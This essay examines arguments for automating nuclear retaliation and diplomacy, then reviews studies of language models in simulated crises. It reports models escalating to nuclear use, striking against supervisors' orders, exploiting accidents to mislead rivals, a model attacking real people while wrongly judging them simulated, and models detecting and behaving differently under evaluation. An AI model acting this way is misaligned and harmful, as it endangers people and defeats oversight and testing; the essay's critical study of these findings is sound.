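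But they worry just as much about stealthy cruise missiles that fly low, on routes that are hard to track by radar. A machine can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. Automation helps only with attacks that sensors detect early enough for a machine to respond but too late for a person to, a narrower class than "fast attacks".

The follow-up also has a more careful plan. Soon after taking office, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would show him the response he had chosen for the most similar case. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. The president would switch to automatic only in a crisis, and would tell the rival so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree that an attack was under way, and if they disagreed, a person would step in.

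Getting a president to think about nuclear war before missiles are in the air seems clearly good, but manual mode alone achieves that. Automatic mode has the same weakness as Eisenhower's predelegation. If the real attack resembles none of the rehearsed ones, the president will not have judged which of them is closest.

Agreement between algorithms is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that designers would have to train such software on simulated attacks because there have been so few real ones. Three algorithms trained on the same simulations could easily make the same mistake. Even a system that works as intended can produce wrong results from bad inputs. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an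 American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

People who make a broader speed argument often talk about "hyperwar". In a passage quoted by the American Security Project, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, define it as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, they predicted warfare at speeds nobody can fully anticipate. Deeks thinks states may come to see automated force as necessary protection against such warfare, according to the abstract accompanying UVA Law's interview.

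Hyperwar is mainly a prediction about how fast fighting will be once it begins. That gives an army a reason to automate its air defences, but it doesn't mean the decision to fight must be equally fast. The two are still indirectly linked, because leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly may, as Horowitz notes, adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack.

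### Schelling's black box and Kahn's machine

The argument from commitment starts from the problem that a threat of nuclear retaliation may not be credible. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities, striking back will not restore them and may bring further attacks. A surviving leader might reasonably decide not to retaliate, and a rival who expects this has less to fear from attacking.

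The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can gain by giving up the ability to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, discusses Schelling's "little black box", a device that would start a war automatically if a rival crossed a stated line. Schelling thought that the more automatic the box was, the less reason the rival would have to test whether its owner would back down.

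For an automated threat to deter a rival, the rival must know about it, believe it will be carried out, be able to tell what would trigger it, and prefer to avoid triggering it. If all of this holds, the threat is never carried out. Human leaders can't offer the same certainty, because they can always change their minds.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer connected to sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on the country, for example, the computer would set off a device that killed everyone on Earth. Persuasion could not stop the retaliation. Kahn thought this "doomsday machine" would be an almost ideal deterrent, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a failure, however unlikely, would kill too many people.

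Making retaliation more certain adds little deterrence when a threat is already credible. If a rival weighs gains and losses by their probability, and would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, a chance of retaliation of about 1% is enough to deter it. Almost any human leader who has just suffered a nuclear attack would be at least that likely to retaliate. A machine's certainty therefore adds most to threats that people find hard to believe, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons over a small conquest, which are also the worst threats to carry out.

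### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, dates from the 1980s. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on only if it feared losing control of its forces. The system would then use radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Rockets carrying transmitters would then broadcast the launch order to the nuclear forces.

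Horowitz reports disagreement over how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Accounts also differ on whether a person still had to act. If officers in the bunker decided whether to launch, Perimeter was predelegation with an automatic trigger. War on the Rocks describes loss of contact leading to a launch with no officer in between, which would be much closer to Kahn's machine. According to Lowther and McGiffin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said the system is improved and functioning. Johnson mentions media reports that it now uses AI. Outsiders have no good way to check either claim.

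Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, and the wider public learned of it only in 1993. A system the United States had never heard of couldn't deter it, so the secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant partly for the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death can wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching before the missiles land. On this reading, Perimeter gave people more time to decide. I think this is the best argument for limited automation, although leaders would have to trust the machine both to retaliate and not to fire early.

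### An experiment on automated threats

Schelling's reasoning depends on the claim that people take a threat more seriously when a machine will carry it out. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments that tested this claim in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024.

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he keeps the final decision. In the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if its sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia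 would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces with missiles or strike aircraft, and said whether Britain should help with such an attack.

The second and third studies dropped a sentence stating outright whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, which made the two versions more alike. The MPs in the third study read both versions in random order. The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

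| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to back down | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | 9 points higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of participants who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the other participants. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on which version they read.

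The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet automation made them more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that an AI system would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 draft also reports that MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% when the threat was vaguer and did not mention it. Making the threat explicit raised that figure by about four points, and automating it added less than one.

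In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems right. The results give some support to Schelling's psychology. They are much weaker evidence on whether automation would prevent wars, because the machine in this scenario protects an invasion. Respondents also knew for certain that the system existed, which no real government would.

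### Counting the false alarms

Any gain in deterrence has to outweigh the wars the machine starts by mistake. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a real attack comes once a century, the system catches 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm a decade. Over a thousand years, it would catch an average of 9.9 out of ten attacks and give 100 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about one a century.

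Automatic mode removes the person who checks the alarms, and that check makes a large difference. If a duty officer in Petrov's position stopped nine in ten false alarms and passed on nine in ten real ones, about 47% of the alarms she passed on would be real.

Automation lowers the expected number of wars only if it prevents more attacks than it adds false-alarm wars. Let a₀ be the yearly chance of an attack without automation, a₁ the chance with it, and f the number of false-alarm wars that automation adds each year. Then f must be less than a₀ − a₁. If automation halves the chance of attack from 1% to 0.5%, f must be below 0.005, or fewer than one false-alarm war every 200 years on average.

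If every false alarm started a war, a system with one false alarm a decade would raise the yearly risk of war from 1% to 10.5%. To keep the risk at 1%, something would have to stop 19 out of every 20 false alarms from starting a war.

Lowther and McGiffin reasonably reply that the president would use automatic mode only in a crisis. If it were on for 18 days in an average year, or 5% of the time, a false alarm would occur while it was on about once in 200 years, which is the break-even point. Most real attacks would probably come in a crisis too, so the system might keep much of its deterrent value. But false alarms are also likely to be more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and jamming each other's sensors.

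Proving that a system is good enough would be harder still. A state would need about 600 years without a false-alarm war to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that such wars happen less than once in 200 years. Simulations are quicker, but they cover only the accidents that somebody thought to include.

### Forces that can wait

A state whose weapons can survive a first strike has much less need to hurry. Lowther and McGiffin accept this as an alternative to their own proposal. The United States could put missiles on roads and railways, absorb an attack and respond afterwards. They object that the first strike would kill many Americans and might kill the country's leaders, and that the change would disrupt a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

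The deaths are a weak objection, because automatic retaliation wouldn't stop missiles that were already on their way. The loss of the leadership is more serious, since surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can order them to fire. The United States already relies on people rather than a machine to deal with that risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes the E-6B, an aircraft that can serve as a command post. If the command centres on the ground stop working, a senior officer on board can direct nuclear operations with a staff of about 20. The aircraft trails a long wire antenna to reach submarines and can send launch commands to land-based missiles.

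A defender of automation could answer that AI will make hiding harder. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors might detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters. Horowitz takes this seriously but doubts it will be decisive. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved again, and the physics of underwater communication makes it hard to follow submarines in real time.

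He expects states that are confident they can strike back to take fewer risks with AI. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a state with a small arsenal that a rival could destroy in one strike. But such a state will often have poorer sensors and less money for testing, so its machine would probably give more false alarms.

### Making a rival believe it

Schelling's driver throws out the steering wheel where the other driver can see it, but software is harder to display. Schwartz and Horowitz think a government would be very unlikely to share its launch system's code, in case an enemy found a weakness. Feaver and Geers saw the same problem with predelegation, where revealing some information helps deterrence but too much helps the enemy defeat the system.

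A government could test its machine in public or announce that it was on, and its leader would lose some reputation if the announcement turned out to be false. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the rival needn't be certain, because a reasonable suspicion might make it cautious. But that limits how much this supports delegation, because if suspicion is enough, a government can get much of the benefit by bluffing, without the danger of building the machine. Once rivals realise this, they will discount honest announcements too.

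Any sensible government would want an off switch in case the machine was about to fire by mistake. But a rival that knows about the switch can still hope that someone will use it, which restarts the contest of nerves that the machine was supposed to end. Removing the switch strengthens the commitment but also makes accidents worse. Hackers could weaken the commitment too, because a rival that thinks it can disable the machine has little reason to fear it.

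A reply to the 2019 proposal, also in War on the Rocks, called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster" and said its supporters were too optimistic about future automation. Lowther and McGiffin's later plan, with its manual mode and disagreeing algorithms, meets some of that criticism by putting people back into the process, but this also makes the threat less automatic.

### Two automated states

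If automation gives one state an advantage, its rival will want it too. In chicken, that means two drivers without steering wheels.

A war can result even if neither system malfunctions. Suppose each system answers the other's last move with one 1.5 times as strong. If the first move has a size of 1, the tenth has a size of about 38. If A's system answers at 1.5 times the strength of the last move and B's at half, the exchange dies out, because 1.5 × 0.5 is less than 1. But if B's system answers at 0.8 times, the exchange grows, because 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2. B's system would then end up in an escalating crisis even though it always responds more mildly than it was provoked. B's engineers couldn't discover this without knowing how A's system behaves, which is the problem Deeks's two fleets of underwater vehicles ran into.

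The margin for such surprises could be very thin. Suppose each state faces a 1% yearly chance of attack by the other, for a total of 2%. If both automate, and each system halves the chance of attack but adds a 0.4% chance of a false-alarm war, the total falls to 1.8%. Both systems pass the break-even test, but one extra war every 500 years from their interaction would cancel the gain.

The nearest real example is the financial "flash crash" of 2010. Schwartz and Horowitz recall that automated trading helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of value in minutes, before the market recovered. Exchanges could halt trading and cancel some of the trades, but no authority above two states can cancel a missile strike.

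Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about how they deploy autonomous military systems. That would help with patrol boats and drones, but for nuclear launch systems, governments would have to reveal what they most want to hide. A required pause before each response would work better because it gives people time to telephone each other, but a state that could accept the pause would not need the machine's speed.

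### Retaliating and choosing to fight

The arguments from speed and credible threats concern an attack that has begun or seems to have begun. Full diplomatic automation would also let a machine choose war when nobody was attacking, and neither argument justifies that.

A state that chooses to start a war also chooses when, so it can nearly always wait for a cabinet to meet. The closest thing to an exception is a pre-emptive strike on a rival that seems about to attack. Lowther and McGiffin discuss pre-emption, but as a separate option in which the president would act on intelligence that an attack was coming. Such intelligence usually builds up over days, and it is the kind of evidence that most needs a sceptical reader.

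The commitment argument is weaker. Schelling's box deters because it follows a fixed rule that the rival knows. A Level 5 system would pursue a broad goal and use its judgement, so a rival could not be sure what would provoke an attack or whether staying behind a stated line would prevent one. The system might also conclude, as the surviving leader did, that retaliation no longer served any purpose. Computers disregard the consequences of carrying out a threat only if nobody has built them to weigh consequences. A system that ran a country's diplomacy would have to weigh them constantly, which would make its threats less credible.

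Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as air-defence missiles, which are useful only for a very short time and do less harm if someone fires them without authority. The same reasoning applies to machines. A system that shoots down incoming missiles gains a lot from speed, and its mistakes can be terrible but are less likely to start a war than a strike on another country's soil.

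Beyond that, the two arguments support at most a narrow form of automatic retaliation. It would respond to a large attack that different kinds of sensor had confirmed, follow a rule that the current leader had approved, and operate only during a crisis, in a state that had no better way to protect its forces and chain of command. It would also have to meet a standard of reliability that no one knows how to verify. A government that wanted to let a machine choose its wars would need another reason, most plausibly that the machine would judge a crisis better than people do.

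## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have tested the judgement of language models, the AI technology behind chatbots, by having them act as a state's leader or adviser in a simulated crisis.

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but every model escalated early on, and most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States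 and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers.

Those models are long out of date, but Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from 12 later models. Some of these launched nuclear strikes despite their supervisor's orders not to, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a risk-taking leader. The crises included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and fear of a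 first strike.

Every turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and whether the rival's actions had matched its past statements. It then forecast the rival's next move and rated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

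The game also included accidents. Any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5–15% chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. The rules allowed a state to admit its mistake publicly, but models sometimes exploited the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now overestimated how much risk it would take, which would help it keep the territory it had gained.

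The table shows how far each model went and how often it beat the others.

| Model | Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a threat against cities or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
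| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use (a strike with a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon) or a higher level. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns. The count may overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities, not strikes. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action.

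GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when a game had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it reached the level of nuclear use every time and won six of eight games. In one 20-turn game, after 18 turns that Payne describes as restrained, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 and called them "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned them into an attack on the rival's cities. In another game, Gemini noted the risk of a sudden strike but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

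Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, losing also meant the destruction of the model's state or regime, which might explain the change just as well. The race for minerals is a cleaner test, since it had a deadline but no threat to survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons there, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own, although the model played only two such games. Sensitivity to deadlines would be a serious weakness in a diplomatic system, because every ultimatum sets one.

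Payne's most worrying result is that no model ever chose an option that involved giving ground, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the 30 options did so, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and the models made about 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never offered the other side anything. This is a more serious limitation in diplomacy than in military command, because diplomats need to be able to make concessions.

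The models' signals were not very dependable. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it did more than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. A foreign ministry that had learned to trust such a system in low-stakes talks, such as those about fishing quotas, would be wrong to trust it in a crisis. Threats also worked poorly. The other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, which is some evidence against Schelling's idea that a frightening commitment makes a rival back down, at least when the rival is another language model.

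The game's rules and instructions probably encouraged some of this behaviour. Territory went to whichever side chose the more escalatory action, and a threat against cities earned its full value only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The instructions for the alliance scenario warned that backing down would make allies defect, and those for the first-strike scenario said that failing to act first "means certain destruction". A human who wanted to win might also have refused to make concessions. The rules do not explain everything, since three models behaved very differently under them, but nobody can say how much they do explain because no humans played.

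### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses a very large number of short questions instead of a few long games. Two international relations specialists wrote its 151 scenarios, drawing partly on research into past crises. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The others are about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping another state from acquiring them, and joining arms-control agreements.

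The researchers put different real countries into the same scenarios and sometimes added a sentence to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models from American and Chinese developers and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

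This looks much more restrained than Payne's tournament, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the difference is that Payne counted games while the benchmark counts single answers. Payne's games lasted an average of 16 turns. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would have about a 28% chance of using one at least once in 16 decisions. That is still well below GPT-5.2's 64%, and the remaining gap may come from Payne's scoring, his scenarios or the way a long contest builds up. A system in charge of all diplomacy would face a long series of decisions, so a low rate per answer should not reassure its owners much.

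The answers depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because some states threaten nuclear use earlier than others as a matter of doctrine. Adding two sentences, one about a danger to the state's survival and one about a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, significantly increased the rate of nuclear options for three models, by four to eight percentage points. GPT-5.2 was one of the three, which fits its behaviour in Payne's more desperate scenarios.

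Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the seven other models. A government that tested a diplomatic system only on crises could miss behaviour that leads to crises.

### When the first answer is final

The benchmark's most important finding for full diplomatic automation is that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs of a model gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of these prompts, runs of the same model split between nuclear and non-nuclear advice. On 11%, the answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

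Suppose a system would threaten nuclear force in one run out of five. A president who uses it as an adviser can ask five times, see that the answers differ, and conclude that the case is close or that the system is unreliable. A Level 5 system runs once and sends the result, so the state has a 20% chance of making a nuclear threat. If it does, neither its own officials nor the rival will know that the same system, given the same cables, would usually have done something else, and the rival will reasonably treat the threat as policy.

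Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some variation between runs, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. Fixing both would make a system repeat the same answer far more often, but that would still be only one of the answers it might have given, and small changes in the question could produce another. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording a military crisis changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

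A better remedy is to run the system several times and take the majority answer. If it would choose a nuclear threat in 20% of single runs, a majority of five runs would do so only about 6% of the time. This would help most with a model such as DeepSeek, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which its runs were split between nuclear and non-nuclear answers. However, voting also strengthens a consistent bad tendency. If the system chose the threat in 60% of single runs, voting would raise the chance to 68%. Nor does consistency prove good judgement, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

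A split vote would also be a sensible reason to call in a human. But a system that refers every close decision to a person is no longer fully automated, and close decisions about war are the ones people most want to make themselves.

### From the simulation to a real crisis

Multiple-choice questions exclude much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies, asking for more information or making a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses and in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. All 14 proposed some kind of conditional cooperation. So the models can suggest compromises when the format allows it, which slightly weakens Payne's finding that they never make concessions.

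The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. The scenarios are severe, and nobody knows what a group of generals or foreign ministers would choose in them, so it is hard to judge how alarming a 23% rate of nuclear options is. Experts might also disagree with one another, or change their own answers a week later. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of humans and models is useful here, but it covered older models and had no nuclear options.

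Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, and there appear to be no published crisis experiments on models of that generation. These models might show better judgement, or they might only produce better explanations. Earlier results give no strong reason to expect improvement. Escalation appeared in the 2024 models, the 12 models that Xu and colleagues tested, and Payne's three, though the experiments differ too much to show a trend.

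The models may have escalated only because they were playing a game. Payne's instructions made one leader unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that played him faithfully would behave badly because the role required it. The models may also have treated the scenario as one in which nobody could die. People behave differently in war games too, and a student who chooses to destroy Moscow in a seminar exercise is not a danger in real life.

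This defence is weak because a model may be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Other developers' models gave similar results.

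An automated foreign ministry could mistake a real crisis for an exercise, the reverse of the Soviet Union's mistake during the NATO exercise of 1983. Real crises are full of implausible coincidences, missing information and messages that seem made up, so a system might well find reasons to doubt that a crisis is real.

### Whether testing could certify a system

Before giving a machine the power to go to war, a government would presumably want someone to certify that it was fit to hold that power. Testers could run enough trials to detect even a rare failure. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an unjustified war in each crisis would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent test crises without starting one, and Jensen and colleagues collected more than a hundred times that many responses. But they had only 76 scenarios about escalation, and running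 the same scenario again does not create a new crisis.

An examiner would also have to mark the system's answers, and the benchmark deliberately has no answer key because experts disagree about what a state should do. Most people would agree that a system should not bomb a neutral country over a trade dispute. They would be much less likely to agree on whether it should fight for an ally that is losing ground, and a certificate that covered only the easy cases would be of little use.

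An AI system may also behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief. Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 provide more direct evidence. In 43% of them, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) complains that Anthropic has said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

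*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Performance varied with the purpose a model attributed to the test. Models succeeded in 61% of runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 23% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference.

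A model's behaviour in a simulated crisis may depend on what the simulation appears to test. If a model takes Payne's tournament for a test of strategic skill, it may play ruthlessly for that reason, and his results could exaggerate the danger. A government's certification exam could hide the danger, because a model that recognises it as a test of restraint may act more gently. The same system could look dangerous in the tournament and still pass the exam, and neither result would show what it would do in a war.

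Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test runs that none of their models could reliably tell apart from real use. A convincing test of a war crisis would be much harder to build, because nobody has records of a real automated foreign ministry in a crisis to imitate, and a simulated one would need years of consistent cables, newspapers and satellite images. Even a convincing test may not stay convincing. According to Infobae, OpenAI reported in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that each new generation of its models gets better at spotting tests.

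A ministry could avoid simulation by running the system on its real diplomatic cables for several years while humans kept making the decisions. If the ministry never revealed whether the system's orders took effect, there would be no artificial setting to detect. This seems the best test available, and it would expose a system that routinely ordered mobilisation. But few of those years would contain a serious crisis. And once the humans departed from the system's recommendations, the world would respond to what the humans did, so nobody would learn where the system's choice would have led.

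A state that cannot certify the system beforehand might hope to catch mistakes in use, for example by having a second AI system read the first one's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring would also have to stop a bad message before it reached the rival.

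Testing can rule a system out, but it cannot currently show that one is safe enough to be authorised to declare war. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to have detected that it was in a simulation. This rule is sensible here because a state can survive mistakenly rejecting a safe system.

### Advising a tired leader

There is also a decent case for using AI models in a crisis, because humans handle crises badly. Leaders sleep little, worry about their careers and get angry at people who have humiliated them. A model has no career to protect and can process every cable equally thoroughly at any hour. It can also set out the rival's case without anyone questioning its loyalty, which few advisers can do.

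In Payne's transcripts, Claude's forecasts were close to the rival's actual move about two thirds of the time. In one game, it recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, a possibility many human leaders have missed, and it de-escalated.

But insight did not reliably lead to restraint. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened the rival's cities. Emotion can also help in a crisis. Payne points out that intense fear influenced how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, and a model that lacks anger presumably lacks that fear too. An angry leader can still influence a calm adviser, probably by asking the question angrily. If a sentence or two about national survival can make some models more likely to recommend nuclear threats, a furious president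 could get the advice he already wanted.

Researchers should first collect the human baseline that Jensen and colleagues call for, by having many experts answer the same scenarios as the models, preferably more than once. If the experts chose nuclear threats in 30% of cases and changed their minds half the time, the models would compare rather well. Next, researchers could put teams of experienced officials through a long simulated crisis, keep them all short of sleep, and give a model's advice to some teams chosen at random. Judges who did not know which teams had help would then assess the decisions. This would compare leaders with and without a model, which is the choice a government faces.

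Forecasts of real events would be harder to dismiss as a game. A ministry could record predictions from a model and from its own analysts about whether a rival will mobilise, accept an offer or break a ceasefire, and score both against what happened. A few years of this would produce hundreds of results without requiring a war. If the model were clearly more accurate, leaders would have a strong reason to take its forecasts of rivals' behaviour seriously, but they would still need other grounds for letting it decide what their own state should risk a war over.

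## Whether a machine could hold legitimate authority over war

An AI system might have no right to decide on war even if it forecast rivals' behaviour better than any ministry, a legislature had lawfully given it the war power, and its engineers could find no faults in it. Legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind others, doesn't follow from legal permission or skill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three senses of authority: being justified in giving orders and enforcing them, having the power to create duties by giving orders, and having a right to be obeyed. A machine might have the first without the others. If it began a just defensive war, its action could be justified even though its call-up order gave no reservist a duty to report for service.

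### Aquinas, Kant and Fabre

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas listed the ruler's authority first among his three conditions for a just war, followed by a just cause and a right intention. He argued that a private person may not declare war because he can take his grievance to a court, and because only those responsible for the community may summon its people to fight.

Aquinas's argument depends more on the office than on who holds it, although he assumed that a person would have care of the community. On his view, a system that had broken into a defence ministry's network would have no authority, even if its cause were just. If the community had properly put a system in charge, that system might have some authority, provided that a community may put a machine in charge at all.

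Immanuel Kant gave citizens a much larger role. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he considered the argument that a ruler may use up his subjects in war as a farmer uses up his potatoes and cattle, because far fewer subjects would exist without the state. Kant replied that citizens are ends in themselves and share in making the law, so they must consent, through their representatives, both to war in general and to each declaration of war.

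Full diplomatic automation fails this test by definition, because nobody approves each particular war. If representatives voted on each of the machine's proposals, the machine would only be an adviser. But many human governments fail the test too. British law doesn't require a vote before going to war, and President Trump began hostilities with Iran without one. Kant could still be right, since a standard can be sound even if states often break it. But anyone who uses his standard to deny machines legitimate authority over war must also deny it to presidents who start wars without a vote.

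Cécile Fabre rejects the authority requirement. In *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), she starts from the rights of individuals, who keep their claim to defend themselves even without a state. A persecuted minority with no recognised leader may fight a just war if it meets the other conditions. On this view, a defensive war would not wrong the aggressor's soldiers merely because software had ordered it.

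That seems right, but it only addresses the enemy's complaint. A conscript on the machine's own side can accept that the war is just and still ask why this system is entitled to send her to fight. Fabre's argument supports a permission to fight, but a state at war also claims the power to make people fight and pay for it.

### The always-right adviser

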